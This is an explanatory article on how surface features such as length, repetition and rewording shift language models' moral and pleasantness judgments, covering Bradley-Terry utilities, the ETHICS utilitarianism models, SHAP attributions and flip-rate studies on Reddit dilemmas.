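# How length, repetition and other surface features affect language models' value judgments

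## How language models express value judgments, and what robustness means

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and people can instruct it in ordinary language. People sometimes ask these models for value judgments, such as how bad it was to read a partner's messages, which of two accidents is worse, or which of two answers would serve a user better. Researchers study the replies to find out what values a model acquired in training, and AI developers collect them in bulk to rank models and train new ones.

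Any text that a model judges has a substance, which is what it describes or claims, and a surface, which includes its length, spelling, layout and repeated words. The surface can change while the substance stays the same. The clearest example is padding, which is added text that carries no information relevant to the judgment. If a model rates a broken leg as worse when its description is padded, the score no longer measures only the injury. How often this happens may depend on what the model is judging. Much more research deals with answers to users' questions than with scenarios, which are short texts describing an event, an action or a state of the world, and results about answers may not hold for scenarios.

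### Scores, comparisons and verdicts

A language model can express a value judgment as a number on a scale, a pairwise comparison or a verdict. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and four models to rate short descriptions of behaviour from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In a pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two items, and in a verdict, it picks a category. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used both. The model chose between action A and action B for some scenarios, and had to answer "It's good", "It's acceptable" or "It's wrong" for others.

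Researchers can record the answer a model prints or, as Shaw and colleagues did, measure the probability it gives to each possible answer. Probabilities show changes that the printed answer doesn't, such as a drop from 95% to 60% on "It's wrong", which leaves the printed words the same.

A model's comparisons may not agree with its scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models assess 29 pairs of good answers, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer separately out of ten 50 times. On average, the scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points with one model and 0.36 with the other. The models still picked winners, and 13.6% of comparisons went against the majority choice for that pair. The study is small and deliberately used close pairs, but it shows that a comparison can look decisive even when the scores barely differ.

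### From comparisons to utilities

Comparisons come in pairs, and a researcher usually wants one number per item. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The logarithm of the strength is the item's utility, U. Written with utilities, the model becomes

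$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(U(A) - U(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid turns any difference in utility into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives nearly 1, and a large negative one gives nearly 0. A statistician collects many comparisons and looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

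In an invented example, scenario A has utility 1.2 and scenario B has utility 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the model prefers A with probability 0.62. Padding B with sentences that add no information raises its utility by 0.8, to 1.5. The difference is now -0.3 and the probability of preferring A falls to 0.43, so the model now favors B, although the substance of both scenarios is unchanged. If padding had raised both utilities by 0.8, the probability would have stayed at 0.62.

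Only differences between utilities matter, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no prediction. A utility of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and statisticians fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making all the utilities sum to zero. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) trained models to rate the pleasantness of everyday scenarios with a single number, and accordingly tested only whether the numbers put pairs of scenarios in the right order. Even differences need some care. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, notes that utilities are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If nobody ever compared a poem with a piece of code, there is little evidence for the gap between their utilities.

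The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a consistent ranking exists. If a language model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no three utilities can reproduce those choices. Fang and colleagues note that 100 items have 4,950 pairwise probabilities, all of which Bradley-Terry has to produce from 99 independent numbers. The fitted utilities can therefore be a poor summary of the choices.

### Reward models, model judges and shortcuts

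Answers to users are mostly scored by one of two kinds of scorer. The first is a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but computes each score from the user's question and the answer instead of storing a utility for each item, so it can score answers that no person has compared. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores, so an error in the reward model passes into the language model.

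A model judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare texts. It needs no special training. Published rankings of chatbots rely on such judges. In the MT-Bench benchmark, the judge rates answers from 1 to 10, and in AlpacaEval 2 it compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

Either scorer can rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data without being the reason for it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how this happens in reward models. It divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only tend to accompany the answers people chose. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting which answer people chose. If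 they usually chose the longer one, a score that rises with length predicts well, and the training objective doesn't distinguish it from a score that rises with accuracy. The shortcut becomes visible only when length and accuracy differ, as in a long answer that is wrong.

### Two demands

A robust value judgment stays the same when only the surface of the text changes, and it changes in the proper direction and by a reasonable amount when the substance does. Srivastava and colleagues call these properties invariance and sensitivity. Robustness is often treated as invariance alone, but a model that gave every scenario a score of zero would be perfectly invariant and still useless, because its scores would not reflect changes in substance.

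The experiment by Schröder and colleagues shows a failure of sensitivity. They took 30 scenarios from earlier psychological studies and greatly changed the meaning of each by changing very few words. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him"; in the rewritten version, the person does it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from -2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from -3.90 to -3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people (374 took part, each seeing only one version) and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, with the other three models in between. GPT-4o-mini would have scored very well on a test that measured only invariance.

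These are older models, and later ones may interpret wording more accurately. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard for comparison. People gave an average rating of +1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, which suggests that many of them misread the sentence as the one they expected.

Both demands assume that one can tell surface from substance, and counting words is not enough to do this. Changing "a painful burn" to "a very painful burn" adds only one short word, but it adds intensity, so the score should be somewhat worse. "A painful burn and a broken wrist" adds a second injury and should score worse still. "A painful painful burn" contains a typo and should score the same as the original. "A very, very painful burn" is harder to judge, because writers do repeat words for emphasis and a reader may reasonably interpret the repetition that way.

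Longer passages raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in a crisis, longer replies scored higher than shorter replies to the same task, with a correlation of 0.43. This need not reflect a bias towards length, because the clinicians who wrote the criteria wanted a crisis line, a safety plan and a question about access to means of self-harm, all of which take words. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), patient descriptions that a model wrote from a detailed specification conveyed a stronger sense of current threat than descriptions written without one, but the difference almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. Shortening the longer texts would not have made the comparison fairer, because the extra words conveyed the threat.

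Relevance also depends on the question. Shaw and colleagues wanted to place emotional but morally irrelevant passages before moral scenarios, so they took short personal narratives from a psychological database and removed the extreme ones by hand. They excluded these because the death of a relative, for example, could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties, but they could keep a narrative about a foul smell. Researchers have to make such decisions before testing a model, and readers may reasonably disagree with them.

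### Building a fair test

The basic tool is the matched pair, two versions of a text that differ in only one respect. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used strictly matched pairs to test whether certain internal parts of a model respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. Their pairs differ in one to three tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), as in comforting or mocking a crying child. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so length cannot explain a difference in the model's response. The comparison pairs, about matters such as manners or prudence, use the same sentence templates with an edit of the same size in the same place, and every pair appears with and without the word "morally". With these controls, many of the internal features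 that had looked moral turned out to respond mostly to that word.

A test of padding needs the same kind of control. If the padded version of a scenario also has a gloomier tone, a lower score may come from the tone. Shaw and colleagues included neutral passages as well as pleasant and unpleasant ones, which separates the effect of emotional content from the effect of adding any text. Tests also need to control for the order of the options. In Yagubyan's study, one of the two judges favoured whichever answer came first in 21 of 29 pairs. Shaw and colleagues ran every choice between two actions in both orders and averaged the results.

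Researchers then have to check that an edit did what they intended. Liga and colleagues gave 242 pairs to five annotators who did not know the intended categories, and kept the 227 that passed a rule set before any ratings came in. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite thousands of personal dilemmas from Reddit, and two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites. Both found the central conflict intact in all 100. Of these, 94 passed every check, and the other six had small faults such as a shift in tone or an awkward sentence. Some researchers skip this step. For *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors and slang to texts by fixed rules meant to preserve the content, and they acknowledge that they ran no human study to confirm that the rules did so.

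For sound pairs, the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the change to the text changes the verdict. It has to be compared with the noise floor, the rate at which a model's verdicts change on identical text. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four model judges ten times each on the same inputs, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the output. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was around 5% overall and around 40% on the items where its verdict varied at all. The noise is therefore concentrated in close calls, which are also the cases where a surface edit is most likely to change the verdict.

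The noise floor (how often verdicts change without an edit) and the flip rate (how often they change after one) should come from the same kind of comparison, but often they do not. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had models judge each unedited dilemma three times. GPT-4.1 failed to give three identical verdicts in 3.9% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 13.4%. For edited dilemmas, the researchers compared a single new verdict with the most common of the three original ones. When a model wavers between two verdicts, three runs disagree 1.5 times as often as two, so DeepSeek's 13.4% corresponds to about 9% for one run against another, and usually less for one run against the most common of three. A flip rate just under the published floor may therefore reflect a real effect.

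Studies should report the direction of changed verdicts as well as how often verdicts change. Ryu and colleagues asked four judge models whether an answer to a question that invited a stereotype supported one of two people or neither, then asked again after corrupting about 30% of the words with typing errors. Llama-3.1-8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts, moving from "neither" to one of the people 240 times and the other way twice. GPT-5.4 changed 1.7%, with 30 moves in one direction and 24 in the other. Changes in either direction make single verdicts unreliable. If they cancel out, an average over many texts stays roughly the same, but if nearly all go one way, the average shifts too, and collecting more texts does not correct it.

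A flip rate can miss an effect even when the direction of the flips is reported, because a verdict flips only if the edit moves it past the boundary between the two options. In the earlier invented example, padding added 0.8 to a scenario's utility. If the same padding is added to a weaker scenario that trails its rival by 3, the probability of preferring the rival falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so the choice doesn't change. A count of flips would miss this shift in utility, though it is as large as the one that reversed the order in the earlier example.

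## Models trained to rate the pleasantness of everyday scenarios

Some models output a numerical utility directly, which makes even small shifts visible. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples covering justice, virtue, duty, commonsense morality and utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. Only the utilitarianism part trains a model to produce a utility, which represents how pleasant a scenario would be for the person in it.

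### Collecting and ranking the scenarios

Hendrycks and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write everyday scenarios in pairs or longer sets. The workers ranked the scenarios from most to least pleasant, taking the viewpoint of a typical person from the United States. In one pair, biting into an apple that looks sweet and finding it sour ranks above doing the same with a Tide Pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. In another, learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday ranks above learning of it on one's wedding day. The researchers also collected sets in which every scenario opens with the same sentence, so the ranking has to depend on what follows.

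Seven other workers then re-ranked the neighbouring scenarios in each set, which they saw in random order. The researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with all of its comparisons. This is a fairly weak filter, since a pair could survive even if three of the seven workers preferred the opposite order, whereas the commonsense part of ETHICS required four of five workers to agree with a label. About 23,000 pairs remained, including 13,738 for training.

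### One number per scenario

The researchers fine-tuned several language models on these pairs, meaning that they took models already trained on general text and trained them further on this narrow task. A fine-tuned model reads one scenario at a time, up to 64 tokens long, and outputs its utility, U. If people ranked scenario s₁ as more pleasant than s₂, the training loss for the pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \text{sigmoid}(U(s_1) - U(s_2))$$

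The sigmoid term is the Bradley-Terry probability that s₁ beats s₂, so the loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the order that people chose. If the apple and the Tide Pod have equal utilities, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the apple leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if the apple trails by 2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Like a reward model, it can do this through shortcuts, such as scoring short texts higher if pleasant scenarios happen to be shorter.

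Hendrycks and colleagues expected models to find such cues and built a second test set to expose them. They trained two small models on 80% of the examples, measured their loss on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The examples with the highest average loss became the hard test set, and a sample of the rest became the normal test set. The table gives the share of pairs each model ordered correctly.

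| Model | Test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| BERT-base | 73.4 | 44.9 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

The word-averaging model ignores word order but still ranks two thirds of the normal test pairs correctly, so much of the task depends only on which words appear in a scenario. On the hard test, the model does worse than guessing because the filter selected pairs in which the usual cues suggest the wrong ranking.

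However, the drop in score from the normal test set to the hard one is an imperfect measure of how much models rely on shortcuts. The two models used for filtering were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the hard test set contains the pairs that similar models are most likely to get wrong. BERT-base lost 28.5 points, while GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers did not fine-tune, lost only 8.9. Filtering by loss also selects mislabelled pairs, because a model that ranks such a pair correctly has a high loss on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extra round of consensus checks for the normal test set but not for the hard one.

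### Strange utilities

The problem is easier to see in individual utilities than in the accuracies. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a utility of -1.7, although both sentences describe the same cup. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 1.9 means the model gives the half-full cup an 87% chance of being more pleasant.

Even punctuation affected the utilities. Saving "1000" lives had a utility of 7.7, and saving "1,000" had 8.8. In two other comparisons, the utility fell when the outcome improved, which is a failure of sensitivity. Saving "10000" lives scored 7.3, less than saving "1000", and winning 101,000 dollars scored 14.9, less than the 15.2 for winning 100,000.

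The model also gave the string "jdkfjlsd" a utility of -1.8, almost the same as that of the half-empty cup. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their utility function cannot reject an input, so it assigns a pleasantness score to any text.

These examples were chosen by hand to illustrate good and bad behaviour, so they show that such errors occur but not how often. According to the documentation of *Utilitarian Roberta 01*, a public model trained on the same pairs, the model learned only from a limited number of first-person sentences and cannot interpret highly complex or unusual scenarios. This is one likely reason for the errors, since heavily padded or repetitive sentences would be unusual for such a model.

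### Overlap and disputed labels

A later exploratory study, *Re-thinking the ETHICS utilitarianism task*, examined the dataset itself. Its abstract reports substantial overlap between the training and test data, a marked difference in their distributions, and labels that people did not confirm when they judged the pairs again. The researchers concluded that the dataset needed to be reworked and re-released.

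These faults affect measured accuracy in different ways. Overlap makes a model look better than it is, because the model can answer some test questions from memory. A difference in distribution usually makes it look worse, though some of the difference here is deliberate, since the filter moved the hardest pairs into a test set. Labels that people cannot reproduce limit accuracy. If a new group of people would reverse the ranking of a pair, a model that matches the original label has either learned something about the original workers or been lucky.

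In an independent audit, *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both have professional training in philosophy, relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the duty, virtue and utilitarianism parts of the ETHICS dataset. In the utilitarianism part, they disagreed with the dataset's ranking in 19% of pairs and judged that 17% of prompts needed more context. If their rankings were all correct, a perfect model would match the dataset about 81% of the time, which is roughly ALBERT-xxlarge's accuracy on the normal test.

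That comparison is only suggestive. With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be between roughly 12% and 28%. Two philosophers also may not be better than seven crowdworkers at predicting what a typical American would find pleasant. The philosophers' training is more relevant to another of their objections, that maximising pleasantness is hedonism, which is only one form of utilitarianism. A utility from this task is therefore a rating of how an experience feels, not of how good an outcome is overall.

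Workers who labeled a Japanese dataset also disagreed over pleasantness, as the American workers did. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, built the dataset by the same general method and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.74 for commonsense morality but only 0.18 for utilitarianism. They attribute the low agreement on utilitarianism to the subjectivity of well-being, and they removed the examples on which workers split. People could easily disagree over cases like one of their pairs, which sets the benefit of dry air for drying a futon against the thirst it causes.

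Surface features can most easily change a model's ranking of two scenarios when people disagree about which is more pleasant. If people are split almost evenly, a well-trained model should give the scenarios similar utilities, so a small effect from length or an odd word is enough to reverse their order.

### Dividing a score among words

*Re-thinking the ETHICS utilitarianism task* also reports that sentence length and ungrammatical repetition of words affected the utility models' scores. The researchers found this using Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), a method that divides a model's score among the words of a text. The finding leaves open whether the models rated longer scenarios as more or less pleasant.

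SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the text "painful burn" a utility of -2.6. It gives "painful" alone -2.0, "burn" alone -1.0, and an empty text 0. One can build up the text in two orders:

- If "painful" comes first, it contributes -2.0, and "burn" then contributes the remaining -0.6.
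- If "burn" comes first, it contributes -1.0, and "painful" then contributes -1.6.

The Shapley value of a word is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words can be added to the text. "Painful" gets -1.8 and "burn" gets -0.8, which add up to the full -2.6. Ten words can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP estimates the averages from a limited number of partial texts.

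Suppose the text is "painful painful", and that one copy of the word scores -2.0 and both together score -2.6. Each copy contributes -2.0 when it is added first and -0.6 when it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of -1.3. But a reader would want to know the effect of the repetition, and the second copy lowers the score by only 0.6. Each Shapley value is calculated correctly but is more than twice that effect.

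SHAP alters the input and records how the output changes, so a large value for a word is evidence that the model's score depends on that word. But the altered inputs can be fragments that don't describe a scenario, such as "painful" on its own. A model that assigns -1.8 to random letters will also give every fragment a score, and SHAP includes those scores in its average even though nobody would ask the model to judge the fragments.

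Length can't receive a Shapley value of its own because it isn't a word, so researchers have to infer its influence by comparing the values for shorter and longer texts. That influence is hard to isolate because longer scenarios often contain more events, which should affect a model's rating. Shapley values also don't show how a model came to depend on a word. To find out, researchers would have to examine the training data or retrain the model on different data.

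To test whether length itself affects a model's scores, researchers can change only the length of a text and compare the scores. But a language model told to lengthen a text may also fix its grammar or smooth its tone. *RATE* (2024) proposes rewriting the text a second time, back towards its original length, and comparing the two rewritten versions, so that both include the rewriter's unintended changes. The researchers tried this on a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, where they expected length to have almost no effect. They repeatedly resampled the reviews to make length and positive sentiment more and more correlated. Single-rewrite estimates of length's effect grew steadily more negative, although the classifier had not changed, while double-rewrite estimates stayed the same.

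People can also misread a correct attribution. SHAP results often appear as a sentence with its important words highlighted. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that how important a highlighted word seems to readers depends partly on the word's length and on the words beside it. Highlighted sentences are therefore an awkward way to judge whether a model overrates long texts.

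### Comparing scenarios directly

A utility model scores each scenario in a pair separately, without the other as input. Hendrycks and colleagues also had GPT-3 rate each scenario separately, from 1 to 10, because a prompt containing both would not have given each its own utility. *Re-thinking the ETHICS utilitarianism task* reports that comparing the two scenarios directly improved performance on a hard subset of the data.

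The improvement plausibly comes from seeing both scenarios together. In one ETHICS pair, a mother insists that her child text her during a first date in the first version and insists on coming along in the second. A model that reads both can concentrate on that difference, whereas a model that scores them separately has to place each on a scale that also covers cancer diagnoses and lottery wins. Errors caused by other words can then obscure the small difference in pleasantness between the two versions.

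Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, also used direct comparison. They asked GPT-4 which of two situations a normal American would prefer, and shuffled the order because the test file always lists the better one first. GPT-4 chose correctly in 88 of 100 hard-test pairs, while the earlier fine-tuned systems they list scored between 67% and 76%. The gap is weak evidence that direct comparison helps, because GPT-4 was also far more capable than those systems and the sample was small. The dataset had also been public for three years, and Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes GPT-4 did not train on it.

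The larger model was not consistently better either. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT models, found that GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt led on every ETHICS category except utilitarianism, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large beat it by 1.1%. RoBERTa-large is a much weaker model in general, but fine-tuning may have taught it the tastes or writing habits of this group of workers, which GPT-4 had only a few examples to learn from.

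Directly comparing every pair of 1,000 scenarios takes 499,500 judgments, while scoring each scenario separately takes 1,000. A model can also still favour the longer scenario when it reads both together.

### Rewording commonsense scenarios

A model can score highly on ETHICS and still be seriously unreliable. *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) tested GPT-3 on the short commonsense scenarios, in which a model decides whether the narrator did something wrong. When prompted with labelled examples that shared words with each scenario, GPT-3 reached 94.5% accuracy, slightly above the 93.7% of the paper's human judges. But 59% of its errors were on scenarios where none of the human judges had disagreed with the label. For example, GPT-3 classified packing a dog into a suitcase as not wrong.

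Albrecht and colleagues then reworded scenarios by hand to make GPT-3 change a correct verdict. They list 30 successful rewordings, 15 that changed the verdict from wrong to not wrong and 15 that did the reverse. When they turned "I robbed the old man" into a 32-word account of unburdening him by helping him take out his wallet and moving its contents, GPT-3 no longer classed it as wrong. It did class dropping a sister off at the train station as wrong when the station was described as "no longer abandoned", and pouring hot coffee into a cup as wrong when the narrator "dumped" the "burning hot" coffee.

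The researchers checked these edits more thoroughly than many later studies have checked theirs. Ten people judged each version, and raters also scored how morally different the two versions were, from 1 (least different) to 5. The paper presents the rewordings as practically the same in meaning, but the ratings are more mixed. Thirteen of the 30 had a median rating of 1, another ten had 2, and seven had 3 or 4. In one pair, "I adopted a cat from the animal shelter" became "I wanted the cat, so I took it from the animal shelter", and the share of people who found nothing wrong fell from 90% to 20%. They probably read the second version as theft, so GPT-3's similar judgment is hardly a mistake.

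The rewordings don't show a length bias, even though most made the text longer, because the verdict followed the tone of the added words. Extra words changed the verdict on the robbery to innocent and the verdict on soothing a baby to wrong, the latter when the narrator "subjected" the baby to "a series of small rocking motions and vocalizations". One attack strategy, which Albrecht and colleagues call "rambling justification", is closer to padding. It adds helpful-sounding sentences until the verdict changes, as when someone who shoved children into traffic explains at length that they learned about road safety. But those sentences describe supposed benefits, and raters gave the pair a difference of 3. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have needed an equally long addition with no relevant content.

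They were also looking for failures and didn't report a flip rate, so the 30 cases don't show how often an ordinary rewording would change GPT-3's verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues found one case where a simpler change reversed the verdict. In a scenario about advising a woman to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool", changing her name from Lauren to Ruth lowered BERT-base's probability that the advice was clearly wrong from 55% to 46%. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) altered scenarios from another dataset, Moral Stories, which substantially reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the originals.

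### How far this applies to present models

The utility models were small, were trained on fewer than 14,000 pairs and could take only a few sentences as input. If one of them gave a scenario a lower score when a word appeared twice, the likely causes include the sentences in those pairs and the model's limited ability to parse grammar. A present-day general model is trained on far more text, and people normally use it without fine-tuning it on ETHICS. There is little reason to expect it to have the same quirks, such as giving a higher score when 1,000 is written with a comma.

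The *ETHICS* utility models are dated, but developers still use the same ranking formula to train reward models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper on training AI assistants, treated the utilitarianism task as preference modelling. Training on ranked pairs did significantly better on this task than training a model to imitate good examples, whereas the two methods performed about equally on the ETHICS tasks with yes-or-no labels. The findings on utility models are therefore more relevant to reward models than to a chatbot asked for its opinion, though which surface features a reward model picks up will depend on its own training data.

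Larger models predict people's rankings better. In Takeshita and Rzepka's test, GPT-4o got 93.4% of the utilitarianism pairs right, compared with 59.7% for GPT-4o-mini. But accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure whether a model's judgments stay the same when a scenario is reworded, as the GPT-3 rewordings showed. Small changes to the question can still have large effects too. Rodionov and colleagues found that GPT-4 classified 95% of short commonsense stories correctly when they asked whether the narrator's conduct was acceptable, but only 78% when they asked whether the narrator did the right thing.

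*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports even larger effects, of 69 to 100 percentage points, from varying the prompts for two versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several others. The study tested OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Its prompt changes included replacing "Yes or No" with "No or Yes" and describing the dilemma instead of just naming it. These changes altered the question or the information supplied with it, so the results are evidence that newer models can be sensitive to wording, but not that they share the small models' sensitivity to length and repeated words.

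## Moral verdicts on dilemmas when details are added or removed

To measure how often an ordinary edit changes a model's verdict, researchers have to make the same edits to many scenarios. Hand-picked rewordings, like those that changed GPT-3's verdict on a robbery, cannot show this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Each post is at least 1,000 characters long, and all date from the first three months of 2025, which lowers the chance that the models had trained on them.

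GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every post by choosing one of the forum's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post, and the four judges gave 129,156 verdicts on them.

Some alterations changed only surface features. Others changed the framing, meaning who tells the story or how the narrator presents their own conduct. In separate tests, the researchers changed the task format, meaning the instructions, the answer labels or the order in which the model has to respond.

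### One sentence more or less

Gemini made three surface edits to each post.

| Surface edit | Example | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Add one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens | A remark that the weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Remove one background sentence | The narrator's age, height and weight | 7.9% |
| Change one trivial detail | A conversation now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |

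Together, the three edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude is largely within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. That floor comes from three runs per dilemma, so the last column of the next table shows it divided by 1.5 to estimate how often two runs would differ.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Published floor | Floor, one run against another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
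| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 5.5% |

On the adjusted figures, surface edits seem to have affected the steadier models. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after a surface edit, almost three times the 2.6% expected from noise, and Claude changed 7.1%, compared with an expected 4.1%. The gap is small for Qwen, and DeepSeek changed slightly fewer verdicts than expected. The true noise rates are probably lower than these estimates, because the researchers compared each new verdict with the most common of three verdicts rather than a single one. Beyond noise, the edits probably changed a few verdicts in every hundred.

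Some of those verdict changes may have been justified. Gemini removed a sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, where those facts could easily matter, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Both reviewers found the central conflict intact in all 100 rewrites they checked, but one noticed an unintended change in 19 of them and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that they flagged only one rewrite in common. Small changes of substance are evidently hard to spot, so the excess over the noise floor is better read as an upper limit on the effect of surface features alone.

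Verdicts flipped in both directions about equally often, so the edits did not make the models harsher or more lenient overall. This doesn't quite rule out an effect of length. If longer posts attracted more blame, adding a sentence would make verdicts harsher and removing one would make them more lenient, and the two effects could cancel out when the edits are pooled. Any such effect would be small for a one-sentence change.

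The added sentence was short. Twenty tokens is about 15 words, which lengthens even the shortest posts by only about a tenth. The study did not test heavy padding or repeated words, so its results are a poor guide to either. Ten irrelevant paragraphs might have little more effect than one sentence, or they might make it much harder for a model to pick out the relevant facts. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may respond differently.

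### Why ambiguous dilemmas flip most

The flips were concentrated in a minority of dilemmas. Each post received 12 verdicts after surface edits, three from each of the four models. The models flipped no verdicts on 59% of posts, compared with about 39% expected if 7.5% of verdicts had flipped at random.

To find out which posts were vulnerable, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 unedited dilemmas 15 times. They summarised the spread of its verdicts as normalised entropy, which is

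$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. A model that gives one verdict 14 times and another once scores 0.15, and a model that splits 8 to 7 between two verdicts scores 0.43.

Verdicts flipped more often after an edit when the dilemma had higher entropy. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. In the curves fitted to each model, the chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. These figures cover all the edits, including changes of framing.

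There are two reasons to expect more flips in ambiguous cases, and only one involves the edits. In a close call, a small shift caused by an edit is enough to change the favoured verdict. But a model that is split 52 to 48 between two verdicts will also change its answer about half the time if it judges the same text again. The researchers measured entropy on 14 runs and flips against the remaining one, which avoided one source of error but did not remove the noise from the flips themselves. The correlation therefore overstates how much more the edits affected ambiguous cases.

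How often verdicts flipped also depended on whom they blamed. Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped in 8.9% of cases, compared with 29.8% for verdicts that blamed the narrator and 50.6% for those that blamed everyone. For "no one is at fault", the paper gives 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. On either figure, verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were much less stable than the most common verdict, which blamed the other party. A verdict that everyone is at fault requires both people to have behaved badly enough to deserve blame, so a slight change in how the model judges either of them is enough to overturn it.

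### Changing who tells the story

The two rewrites that van Nuenen and Sachdeva classify as changes of point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, over three times as many as the surface edits. One, which flipped 27.3%, turned the post into a third-person account in neutral language, so that "I dated my ex" became "The main person dated their partner". The other, which flipped 21.3%, kept the first person but removed references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?". The researchers interpret this as evidence that models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant.

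Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The first-person version flipped almost three times as many verdicts as the surface edits did, even though the original posts were already in the first person. Apart from the Reddit slang, it also changed the task. The prompt for the originals mentioned the subreddit and asked for one of its acronyms, such as NTA for "Not the Asshole", while the prompt for the rewritten versions asked who was at fault and offered different labels. To separate the effects of framing and task format, the researchers would have needed verdicts on the original posts with the new labels. Without those, only the further 6 points for the third-person version can be attributed to the change of narrator and the more neutral language that came with it.

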